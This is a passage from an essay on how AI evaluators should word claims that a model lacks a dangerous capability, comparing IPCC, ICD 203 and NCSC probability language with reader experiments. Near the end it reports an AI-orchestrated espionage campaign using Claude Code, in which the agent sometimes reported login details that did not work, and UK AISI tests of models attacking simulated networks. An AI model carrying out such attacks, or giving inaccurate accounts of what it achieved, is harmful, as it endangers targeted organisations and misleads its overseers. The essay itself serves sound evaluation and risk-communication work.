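The authors' choices also affect what policymakers see. The ocean report's summary has about 11 uncertainty terms per page, 98.5% of them confidence terms, compared with about 4 per page in the Fourth Assessment's summaries. Low-end ratings are fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Space is short, and interviewees expected governments to ask why they were being told about things the scientists did not know. Leaving out low-end ratings would do harm in a report on dangerous capabilities, where what the evaluators could not establish may matter most.

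Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were contributing to reports in the Sixth Assessment cycle. The more than 200 who answered the questions about confidence gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. Under the IPCC's guidance note, authors should not assign a confidence level when both are low, but only 12% of respondents declined to give one. The scientists also stated the probability ranges they associated with IPCC terms. When "very unlikely" was paired with high confidence, 42% of their ranges fell within the official 0 to 10%. When it was paired with medium confidence, only 20% did, and the ranges were wider and closer to 50%. Many of the scientists apparently let doubts about the evidence change the probability, as US analysts have done for decades.

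### What the probabilities mean

Dethier finds that the IPCC uses "likely" for two different kinds of number, so it would be unclear what the word measures even if everyone agreed on how the scales relate.

The Gillett study used classical statistics, in which a 90% range comes from a procedure that captures the true value 90% of the time over the long run. The Ribes study used Bayesian statistics, in which researchers update a prior estimate with data. A Bayesian 90% range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given that prior and the data. The IPCC combined both kinds of range to get its range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, so its "likely" is neither purely classical nor purely Bayesian.

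A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 60 independent attempts in a row with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. After 60 failures, a classical statistician can therefore reject a success rate of 5% or more at the usual 5% significance level. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5%. Calculating that probability would require a prior estimate of the rate, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools used in the test.

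Dethier proposes reading IPCC likelihoods only as scores for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the best available method. He concedes that readers learn less from such a score. They cannot infer an error rate from it, and they should not simply use it as a probability in a decision calculation.

He still thinks the loose scheme is useful. Climate scientists use many methods, all of which involve simplifications, and the IPCC has to summarise their work without first settling which method is right. A score of 0.95 shows that the evidence supports a claim well, whichever method produced it. A stricter scheme would also help less than it might seem, because no climate study yields the exact probabilities that a decision-maker would like.

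This defence is good for a summary of scientific knowledge but weaker for inability claims, because developers base decisions about safeguards on those claims, the kind of use Dethier warns about. A score that only ranks claims by their support cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The steps applied to the network-attack claim

The network-attack claim that was rewritten to follow ICD 203 rested on 60 failed attempts on three practice networks. This evidence is all of one type, and it covers a fair number of attempts but few networks. The records are good and the results are completely consistent. The evidence is robust for the claim that the model failed the test, but "limited" seems right for the claim about available methods, because the testers tried only a few of them. Agreement can't be judged from one institute's result alone, but it would be high if the developer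 and an outside evaluator also saw only failures and all three accepted the claim.

Can the institute go on to a likelihood? What it wants to know depends on methods that nobody has tried, and nobody has measured how much they would add. That puts the claim in the top row of the table, where authors give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level:

> The model cannot complete a multi-step attack on a defended company network without human help, under any elicitation method available before April 2027 (limited evidence, high agreement).

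An analyst who followed ICD 203 would have written "very unlikely" and "moderate confidence" on the same evidence. The IPCC wording makes it clearer how little the institute knows, but it is less useful to someone deciding about safeguards because it is consistent with both a 5% and a 40% chance that the model is capable. A developer who proceeds without safeguards is still acting as if the chance were small, even if no number is given.

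The note does allow a numerical likelihood to be based on a formal survey of experts. The institute could ask ten specialists to write down their probabilities before any discussion, then publish the spread. An IPCC author who reported the result as a likelihood should also have high or very high confidence in it. In practice the IPCC has been less strict. In the Fifth Assessment, it said with medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was "very unlikely" to eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C.

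If the institute does give a likelihood, it has to decide which doubts should lower it. Dethier suggests that authors lower the likelihood when they are reasonably sure that a neglected source of uncertainty would weaken the support for a claim, and lower their confidence when they can't tell whether it would weaken or strengthen that support. Better elicitation of a model that has failed every attempt can only raise its measured ability, so doubts about elicitation should lower the likelihood that the model lacks the capability. Real company networks may be easier or harder to attack than the practice ones, so doubt about that difference should lower the confidence level.

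The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so a report can give two ranges for the same claim, each with its own confidence level. Kause and colleagues cite a suggestion by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that a wider range deserves more confidence because it is more likely to contain the true value. An institute could write with high confidence that the model is "unlikely" to have the ability (0 to 33%), and with medium confidence that it is "very unlikely" to have it (0 to 10%). Readers would then see how much confidence falls as the claim gets stronger.

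Evaluators could model their wording on an IPCC sentence about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. The IPCC judged it very unlikely, with high confidence, that the circulation would collapse in the 21st century "for the scenarios considered". Like an inability claim, this is about something not happening, and it includes a time period, a condition, a likelihood and a confidence level. It would break ICD 203's rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, but there is little doubt about what the confidence refers to. Evaluators could use "for the elicitation methods considered" as an equally short condition.

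### When three evaluators agree

In the note, evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines. If a developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator all test the same model, they may not provide three such lines. Their staff have different employers and interests, which helps if the worry is that someone might shade the results, but does not make their errors independent. An outside evaluator who uses the developer's agent software and the same cap on computing power will tend to miss whatever the developer missed. A second team at the developer may add more than that evaluator if it fine-tunes the model.

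A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say each evaluator has a miss rate of 30%. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a real ability in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. Now say that in 20% of cases a shared weakness, such as the cap, makes all three miss it, and that in the other 80% each misses it independently with a probability of 12.5%. Each evaluator's miss rate is still 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three miss the ability is

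0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%.

A fourth evaluator with the same weakness could not bring this below 20%. Someone who removed the cap could.

Evidence of a different type would therefore be more useful than another round of similar tests. Evaluators could fine-tune the model, test each stage of the attack separately, or check whether similar models succeed with a larger budget. They could also use the logs to look for what causes the failures. If the model always loses track of which machines it has broken into, for example, they can ask which tools would fix the problem.

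Agreement is harder to interpret. Kause and colleagues point out that the note gives less guidance on judging agreement than on judging evidence. If three evaluators all fail to elicit a capability, that can easily raise both ratings, the evidence rating because the results are consistent and the agreement rating because the evaluators agree. If their methods share a weakness, both ratings go up for a bad reason. It would be better to ask the evaluators whether they agree that no available method would elicit the capability, because they could accept everything in one another's logs and still disagree about that.

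Disagreement also has a different effect than in climate science. The IPCC can widen its range when a new study of human-caused warming gives a higher figure. But if two evaluators report failure and a third reports a genuine success, that success disproves the claim that no available method works, so nobody should average the results or write "medium agreement".

### Where the analogy with climate science is weak

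An IPCC report takes three to four years. Skea and colleagues describe four meetings of lead authors, each a week long, and two rounds of outside review in which authors must answer every comment. Governments then review the summary line by line. For the physical-science part of the Seventh Assessment, the IPCC (2026) scheduled almost eight weeks, from 10 August to 2 October, for the first expert review alone. Evaluators who test a model before its release often have only a few weeks for the entire evaluation, and a newer model may replace it within months.

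IPCC authors assess research done mostly by other people. A developer that rates the evidence from its own tests as "robust" is assessing its own work, and outsiders may not have the access needed to repeat the tests.

The IPCC's approval process has no real counterpart for claims about AI capabilities either. When governments met in 2021 to approve the physical-science summary of the Sixth Assessment, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally", while Germany asked why another finding was called "virtually certain" rather than a fact. *Uncertainty* describes how some delegates use the calibrated terms to slow the proceedings. Still, the authors had to defend their wording against pressure from both sides. An AI developer's main incentive is to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and nobody with the opposite interest has to approve the wording.

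The most important difference is that an inability claim depends on what inventive people will get out of a model, and their methods change. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way every year, so each new decade of measurements tests the earlier climate findings. In this respect, inability claims are closer to social science, where the IPCC's scheme has worked less well. One contributor told Kause and colleagues that choices, values and behaviour were central to the subject but had to be "shoehorned" into the confidence language.

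Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, address a similar problem by basing confidence statements about climate policies on systematic reviews of the research, and they suggest intermediate steps where no such reviews exist. Evaluators could do something similar for questions that apply across models, such as how much fine-tuning adds to measured hacking ability, or how often tests miss an ability that is later discovered. Studies of several generations of models could build a literature on these questions. Agreement might well be low at first, since UK AISI has found that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to the next.

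## How readers interpret the terms

An institute's verbal scale defines what its writers mean by "unlikely", but readers may never look at the scale, or may still go by their own sense of the word after seeing it. Researchers have tested this by asking people what number a term stands for and, in a few experiments, also observing how people used the information.

### The CIA's survey of analysts and policy staff

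Kent had asked a handful of colleagues what they meant by "serious possibility". Wark asked a much larger group similar questions in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that the CIA released in 1994. He sent a questionnaire to analysts at the CIA, the DIA and the State Department, and a simpler one to policy staff at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He received replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts marked the chances out of 100, in steps of ten, that each of 41 expressions conveyed. Wark considered a term to have an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

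| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Analysts within 10 points | Most common answer, policy officers | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably not | 20 | 85% | 20 | 76% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10 | 77% | 10 | 79% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

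Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. The test is lenient, since a term can pass even if three in ten readers give answers more than 10 points away from the most common one. "Unlikely" passed easily, but one reader in five put it outside 10 to 30%. "Could" and "possibly" failed, which is a good reason to keep both out of a statement about what a model can do. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks, so the disagreement among Kent's colleagues was not unusual.

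Wark also asked about phrases in whole sentences. Among those with no probability term, "we believe ... will not be" was the closest to an inability claim. Both groups most often answered 80, but 63% of the policy officers were within 10 points of that, compared with 76% of the analysts.

Policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. With those readings, if an analyst writes that a model is "highly likely" to lack a capability, the policy officer sees a 20% chance that the model has it, which is twice what the analyst meant.

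The survey was informal, and Wark could not rule out that supervisors or colleagues had influenced some answers. People who dislike putting numbers on words may also have thrown the questionnaire away. Even so, the result for "unlikely" fits poorly with today's US standard, ICD 203, which defines the word as 20 to 45%. The most common reading in the survey is at the very bottom of that range.

### IPCC sentences in 17 languages

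Wark's readers were professionals who worked with such terms every day. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment on the general public that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They surveyed 25 samples in 17 languages and obtained almost 11,000 valid responses. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, participants estimated the intended probability and gave a lower and an upper bound.

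One group read the sentences as the IPCC had printed them and could open the IPCC's table of terms. The other group read them with the official range included, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below gives the share of estimates that agreed with the official range.

| Term | Words only | Words with the range |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
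| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people who read only the words took them to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range in the sentence roughly doubled agreement with the IPCC's ranges for the two "very" terms and helped less with the others. It also helped readers distinguish the terms and made interpretations more similar across languages. Even with the range printed, about two-thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" fell outside it.

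Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, report several explanations for why readers' interpretations differ from the IPCC's official ranges. Language is vague, and people's politics and beliefs about climate change affected how they read the sentences. The ranges also overlap, so it is unclear whether "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. The format of the numbers may also matter. In another experiment the paper cites, readers' interpretations were closer to the official ranges when both ends were printed, as in "0–33%", than when only "< 33%" was.

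Budescu recommended changing the ranges as well as printing them. He, Ho, Dhami and Mandel used American participants' everyday meanings for the four terms to find the cut-off points on which people would agree most. About 40% of the answers that Australian and British participants had given for the IPCC sentences matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Printing the numbers had produced a gain of about the same size.

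Defining terms by popular usage leaves less room for small risks, because most people use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above the IPCC's limit of 10%. An evaluator who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs to distinguish that from 15%. Budescu's proposal would partly solve this by letting authors print a narrower range than the standard one if they had the evidence for it. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)".

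### Where the numbers have to be

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the terms of ICD 203, whose ranges do not overlap. Their 924 participants came from a pool of volunteers, just over half of them in Australia. They read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term, a second could open a table of the ranges through a link, a third saw the range in a box when they moved the mouse over the term, and a fourth was not shown the ranges.

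The researchers scored each answer by dividing the part shared by the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. If someone answered 1 to 15%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%.

| Where the ranges appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
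|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with the link ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. So a scale in an appendix will probably do little for readers of an evaluation report, however carefully the institute has defined it. Brackets in the sentence were the only format that made a large difference, and they add only a few characters.

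The direction of the remaining errors depended on the term. Participants overestimated "almost no chance", which officially means 1 to 5%. For "unlikely", their average best estimate was 29% in the sentences and 22% when the term stood alone, both in the lower half of the official range of 20 to 45%. If an evaluator uses "unlikely" for a 40% chance that a model is capable, a typical reader will think the risk is much smaller than the evaluator does. In an earlier survey by Budescu's group, the average for "unlikely" in IPCC sentences was 44%, so the word has no stable public meaning that a new scale could adopt. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the subject matter or the way the numbers were presented may explain the difference.

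Readers who have the number may not need the word. In an experiment on NATO's scale, about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. NATO defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40% and "likely" as 60 to 90%. Some participants read only the word, some read the word with its range, and the rest read only the range. Among those who read only the word, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were almost the same, at or close to 50%. The other two groups distinguished the low probability from the high one much better, and their results were practically identical, so adding the word to the range did not improve accuracy.

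Some people who answer near 50% apparently don't think the chances are even, but choose the middle of the scale because they can't convert a word such as "unlikely" into a number. About 11% of people who saw only the word answered roughly 50% and gave almost the same figure for their lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% of cases in each of the other groups. An average reading near 50% can therefore come from a mixture of people who understood the term well and people who did not try.

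### The case for words

The usual argument for using words over numbers is that a number looks more precise than the evidence behind it. This objection is serious for inability claims because nobody has measured how often untried elicitation methods succeed, and readers can mistake a figure of 10% next to a table of test results for one calculated from those results. Most people also find words easier to use, and an evaluator who has to give a number may estimate it poorly.

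The preference for words seems to come largely from this vagueness. In the first two experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities*, participants used words more often when the uncertainty came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers more often when it was about how often something happens. The difference shrank greatly in a third experiment, which held the precision of the information constant. Uncertainty about whether a model has a capability is mostly a lack of knowledge, so evaluators will probably prefer words. But they can also express a vague estimate as a wide numerical range. Readers can see how vague the estimate is from "between 5 and 20%", but not from "very unlikely" alone.

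Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, the analyst Barnes promoted putting figures beside the words, as in "*very unlikely* (1/10)". Members of the unit objected at first, particularly to percentages, because they could look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, members got used to the figures and gave more attention to the judgements they were making. This is one participant's account rather than a controlled comparison, but the practice lasted longer than the DIA's use of percentages in the 1970s.

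Writers may also worry about their reputations. In two experiments, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared how credible forecasters seemed when they used words or numbers. Forecasters who had given an event a low probability seemed more credible with numbers if the event happened, and with words if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. An evaluator who expects to be right that a model lacks a capability therefore has a small reason to write "unlikely" instead of a number, even though she would seem more credible with the number if the model later proved capable.

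Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. An implied recommendation can be useful in conversation, as when a friend who says rain is "unlikely" is more or less telling you to leave the umbrella at home. It is a drawback in a report on dangerous capabilities, because the evaluators may have been asked only for the probability, while someone else decides whether the risk is acceptable.

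### What a confidence level does to a likelihood term

All these experiments tested likelihood terms on their own, but intelligence and IPCC reports often add a confidence level. Although the confidence level should not change what the likelihood term means, it did for the climate experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues.

Each expert judged "likely" and "very unlikely" with both high and medium confidence, with and without an IPCC sentence around them. Medium confidence shifted the probability ranges they gave for both terms towards 50% in much the same way. Half of the ranges for "likely" fell inside the official 66 to 100% when the term came with high confidence, but only 18% did when it came with medium confidence. The ranges were only about three percentage points wider on average with medium confidence, so the shift was a larger problem than the widening.

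The design may have exaggerated the effect, because the same people saw both confidence levels and some may have felt they should give a different answer for each. On the other hand, the respondents had contributed to IPCC reports, and most said they knew the guidance. Policymakers who have never read it have even less reason to treat the two scales as separate.

Readers of an inability claim can count the same doubt twice if they use the stated confidence to adjust the stated probability. Suppose an evaluator first puts the chance that a model is capable at 5%, then raises it to 15% because her team did not fine-tune the model. She writes "very unlikely" and adds "moderate confidence", again because of the missing fine-tuning. A reader who treats moderate confidence as a reason to move towards 50% may end up at 25%. If she had written "high confidence" instead, readers would tend to take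 "very unlikely" as closer to zero.

ICD 203's rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence might reduce this problem, but Kause and colleagues tested only IPCC wording, which combines them. They recommend research on whether printing the numerical range would also help experts. Until that is done, printing the range seems a sensible precaution, because a reader who sees "5–20%" has less room to reinterpret the term.

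### Negative and positive terms

So far, the problem has been that readers attach the wrong number to a term. Two terms can also convey the same number and still have different effects. Compare how people might finish these sentences:

- "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ..."
- "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because ..."

Most people complete the sentence "A flood is unlikely because..." with a reason against a flood, such as the distance from the river, but complete "There is a small possibility of a flood because..." with a reason for one. Negative terms such as "unlikely" direct attention to the outcome not happening, and positive terms such as "a small possibility" direct attention to it happening. Most probability scales, including the IPCC's, use negative terms for low probabilities. Anyone who reports that a model probably lacks a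 capability has to choose between the two kinds of term.

#### Decisions in the landslide game

Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, first checked whether negative and positive terms convey similar probabilities. They showed 196 American online workers and 198 British students IPCC statements that used either the official terms or positive versions such as "a very small probability". For the low-probability terms, neither sample's estimates differed detectably between the two versions.

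Fifty-five participants from a British university then played a landslide expert who decides whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions based on forecasts, half worded in negative terms and half in positive terms. Participants earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for an unnecessary one. If they chose not to evacuate, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none if there wasn't.

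With these points it is possible to work out when a player should evacuate. If *p* is the probability of a landslide, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 5 points on average, and staying earns −50*p*. Evacuating is better if

25*p* − 5 > −50*p*, that is, if *p* > 5/75, or about 6.7%.

The landslides occurred with probabilities of 1, 10, 33 or 66%, depending on the forecast, so players should have evacuated in every case except the 1% one. They evacuated more often when the forecast used positive terms:

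| Share of all decisions | Negative terms | Positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to evacuate before a landslide | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated needlessly | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive terms but scored more points, because they avoided many of the mistakes that lost the most points. The value of the added caution therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. A developer is in a similar position if missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards were very burdensome and the harm minor, positive terms would encourage the wrong decision.

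After the game, participants rated the negative terms as more useful, except at the 33–66% level. But they had more trust in forecasters who used positive terms, and blamed them less when a community had stayed and been hit by a landslide. So readers may ask for the wording that leads them to take more risk, and later blame the writer for using it.

#### Consensus and evidence

In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested whether negative terms also affect how well supported a statement seems. They ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total.

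In the first, 301 UK residents imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist said that a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely", or that there was "a small probability" or "a small possibility" of it. Of those who read "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with her colleagues, compared with 26% and 22% for the two positive terms. Participants' average probability estimates for the terms ranged only from 15% to 19%, so differences in perceived probability can hardly explain the gap.

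The likely reason is how people use negative terms in conversation. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just said 10%. "Unlikely" sounds like it is correcting someone's higher estimate. If an institute writes that a model is "unlikely" to be capable of a network attack, readers may infer that other experts believe it is capable of one.

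In Juanchich and colleagues' third experiment, newspaper headlines replaced the discussion, and 414 UK residents estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. Participants inferred more agreement from positive terms for both forecasts, one of rising temperatures and the other of falling rainfall in Africa. They also inferred stronger evidence from positive terms for the temperature forecast, but this effect was not detectable for the rainfall forecast.

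A writer might try to avoid the problem by calling the opposite outcome likely. The fifth experiment tested this on 802 people, who each read one of four IPCC statements about 3°C of warming.

| Statement | Scientists out of 100 who would agree, on average | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
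| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

"Likely ... not" did no better than "unlikely", but the numerical range had much the same effect as the positive term. In an earlier experiment, stating the opposite outcome without the word "not" did help. Participants thought more scientists would agree that warming was "likely" to stay below 2°C than that it was "unlikely" to exceed 2°C, although the statements are equivalent.

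However, the four statements about 3°C caused about equal concern. In the sixth experiment, the effect on perceived agreement was strong when the forecast was for less warming than participants expected, and weak or absent when it was for more. All the participants in these experiments were ordinary UK residents, and Juanchich and colleagues say further research should test climate scientists and policymakers.

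A term can be negative without the prefix "un-". In the first experiment, 86% of people finished "the likelihood is low that the area will be flooded" with a reason against a flood, almost as many as for "unlikely". The IPCC's 2021 report used "low likelihood" more often than "unlikely".

### Three wordings of one inability claim

An evaluator reporting that a model probably can't carry out a multi-step network attack could write that it is "unlikely to be capable", that there is "a small chance that it is capable", or that it is "very likely incapable". These wordings do not always mean the same thing. For each one, the table shows the chance that the model is capable under two of the official scales, and what the experiments suggest readers will focus on.

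| Wording | Under ICD 203 | Under the IPCC scale | Expected focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to be capable | 20–45% | 0–33% | The model lacking the capability |
| A small chance that it is capable | Not defined | Not defined | The model having it |
| Very likely incapable | 5–20% | 0–10% | The model lacking the capability |

An evaluator who puts the chance at 8% could correctly use either official wording under the IPCC scale. She could also write "a small chance", but she would have to print a range with it because neither scale defines the phrase. None of the studies cited here tested statements about AI capabilities, so any prediction about how readers would respond to the three wordings has to be based on studies of statements about weather, landslides and school exams.

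The effect on attention is the most likely to carry over to claims about AI models. It appeared in sentences about exams, floods, landslides and global warming, which suggests that it comes from the phrase rather than the subject. Readers of "unlikely to be capable" will probably think mostly of reasons why the model would fail, for example that it loses track of the machines it has broken into. Readers of "a small chance that it is capable" will probably think more about the question that matters for safeguards, which is what could make the model succeed, such as better agent software.

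It is less certain that this would change decisions. The evidence for more cautious choices comes from one game with 55 players, who decided alone, within moments, and saw the result each time. Many people argue for weeks over whether to release a model, and those who decide may never learn whether they were right. Wording could matter less when readers have a full report in front of them, or more if senior staff see only a one-line summary. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

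The effect on perceived agreement probably depends on what the reader already expects. Someone who expects the model to be capable may take "unlikely to be capable" as a sign that the institute is contradicting other experts on weak evidence. The phrase may not seem odd to someone who thinks the danger is far-fetched, just as the wording made little difference when a forecast went beyond what people expected.

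Readers' interpretation of "very likely incapable" is the hardest to predict. The phrase resembles "likely that warming will not reach 3°C", which suggested little agreement among scientists. But because the negation is only a prefix, readers may treat "incapable" as an ordinary description of the model, much as they accepted "less than 2°C". "Very likely below the capability threshold" has no negation, so readers might find the claim better supported, even though the wording would still draw their attention away from the possibility that the model is dangerous. Tests of these wordings for AI claims should include the threshold version, since developers have an obvious reason to like it.

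Negative terms may also distort claims about how far a model can get. Juanchich and colleagues showed participants a graph of sea-level rise forecasts and asked them to complete a sentence with an amount. In the second experiment, 60% of those asked to name an "unlikely" rise chose one that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". In a practice attack with 30 steps, a model might usually stop around step 10 but twice reach step 18. An evaluator might write that it is "unlikely to get far into the attack" and have step 18 in mind. Readers who take "unlikely" to mean that a result never occurred would picture something beyond step 18 and underestimate what the model has already done.

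The evaluator can avoid some of these problems by writing "a 5 to 10% chance that the model is capable". In the experiment on warming, a numerical range directed attention to the outcome at least as well as the positive term did. In the NATO experiment, people interpreted a range alone as accurately as a range accompanied by words. She still has to choose which outcome the number describes. "A 90 to 95% chance that the model is incapable" is the same estimate, but it emphasizes the model's failure, and a hurried reader may not work out the remaining chance that the model is capable.

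## UK cyber assessments that apply a probability scale to AI

The NCSC already publishes judgements about AI in defined probability terms. It uses the PHIA yardstick in every assessment and prints it near the top, ahead of the judgements. Most of its judgements about AI are that something will happen, but a few are that something probably won't, and these come closest to inability claims:

- In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".
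- In May 2025, the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027".
- Also in May 2025, there was "a remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

On the yardstick, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35% and "remote chance" means at most about 5%. The NCSC concluded from the remote chance of universal access that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and systems that don't. The two terms are consistent, because a 5% chance of universal access leaves a 95% chance of a divide, which is where "almost certain" begins. The two "unlikely" judgements are harder to interpret.

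### The condition behind the 2024 judgement

In 2024 the NCSC assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period, and advised readers to keep this assumption under review. "Unlikely" was therefore the chance of advanced uses if no breakthrough came. The overall chance could have been higher. Say the chance was 30% without a breakthrough and 80% with one, and that a breakthrough had a 20% chance of happening. The overall chance would be

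0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%,

which is a "realistic possibility" on the yardstick. Anyone who quoted the judgement without the assumption may have understated the risk.

The NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. Few developments would meet that definition. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and work through a problem before they answer, probably would not. But someone defending the forecast could argue that they did, and a conditional forecast should not be scored if its condition failed.

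"More advanced uses" has no definition. The closest thing to a definition is an example, "advanced malware generation", given for highly capable states. If an intelligence service had secretly built such a tool in November 2024, the judgement would have been wrong and the public would not have known.

The NCSC also included a table of how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years, on a scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". The entry for highly capable states' malware and exploits is "realistic possibility of uplift", which is a probability rather than an amount. The entry for less skilled attackers trying to move through a network they are already inside is "no uplift". This inability claim has no probability term, although the document defines such terms on its opening pages.

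### "Unlikely", followed by "will need to"

After the judgement on full automation in 2025, the NCSC added: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." This sentence has no probability term, so it reads as certain. If there is a 30% chance that someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks, there is the same chance that skilled people will not need to stay in the loop. The NCSC probably meant to describe the more likely case, but a reader who remembers only that sentence will remember it as a certainty. "Skilled actors will probably need to remain in the loop" would have avoided the problem.

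The word "need" also makes the claim difficult to check. Attackers might keep people involved because the AI cannot finish the job or because they want to control a sensitive operation, and these cases look much the same to outsiders. Human involvement in an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack required it.

In the 2025 text, the NCSC did not repeat the assumption about breakthroughs and instead warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 55 to 75%. This is compatible with its judgement that full automation is "unlikely". For example, if a surprise had a 65% chance, and full automation had a 41% chance after a surprise and a 10% chance without one, the overall chance of full automation would be about 30%. A 41% chance after a surprise is plausible, since the surprise might be in some other part of hacking. But the NCSC did not say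 what would count as a surprise, or whether it had allowed for one when it chose "unlikely".

Then there is the deadline. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027 or until the end of it. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, a software vendor's summary, has "before 2027". From 7 May 2025, when the NCSC published the assessment, that is almost 20 months, while the end of 2027 is almost 32 months away. If the chance was 30% over the shorter period and the monthly risk stayed the same, the chance over the longer one would be

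1 − 0.7^(32/20) ≈ 43%.

So the same view of the risk would count as "unlikely" under one reading of the deadline and a "realistic possibility" under the other. As AI improves, the monthly risk would probably rise, widening the gap between the two readings.

The 2024 assessment included the "unlikely" judgement in the key judgements at the top. The 2025 assessment put it in the body of the text. The lowest term in the 2025 key judgements was "realistic possibility", so someone who read only those would not have learned that the NCSC doubted full automation.

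#### No confidence rating

Neither text gives a confidence rating. The NCSC lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, but does not link any of them to a particular judgement. According to Tech Monitor, Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 text, said that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", so an unpublished version may contain more about the evidence.

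Readers of the public version can't tell whether "unlikely" was based on good intelligence about attackers' tools or on a general impression of how fast AI was improving. They therefore don't know how much a new test result should change the estimate.

### Whether later attacks and tests fit the description

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. A group that it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it.

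People approved important steps during the attacks, so this was not "fully automated". Their involvement may have been needed, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work. The operation was close to "end-to-end", since Claude worked on every stage from scouting to sorting stolen data. Whether it was "advanced" depends on what the word means. A state-backed group attacked many organisations at once, but it relied mostly on widely available hacking tools.

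UK AISI tested models directly by having them attack simulated company networks, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The statement "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would therefore have become false without the release of a new model.

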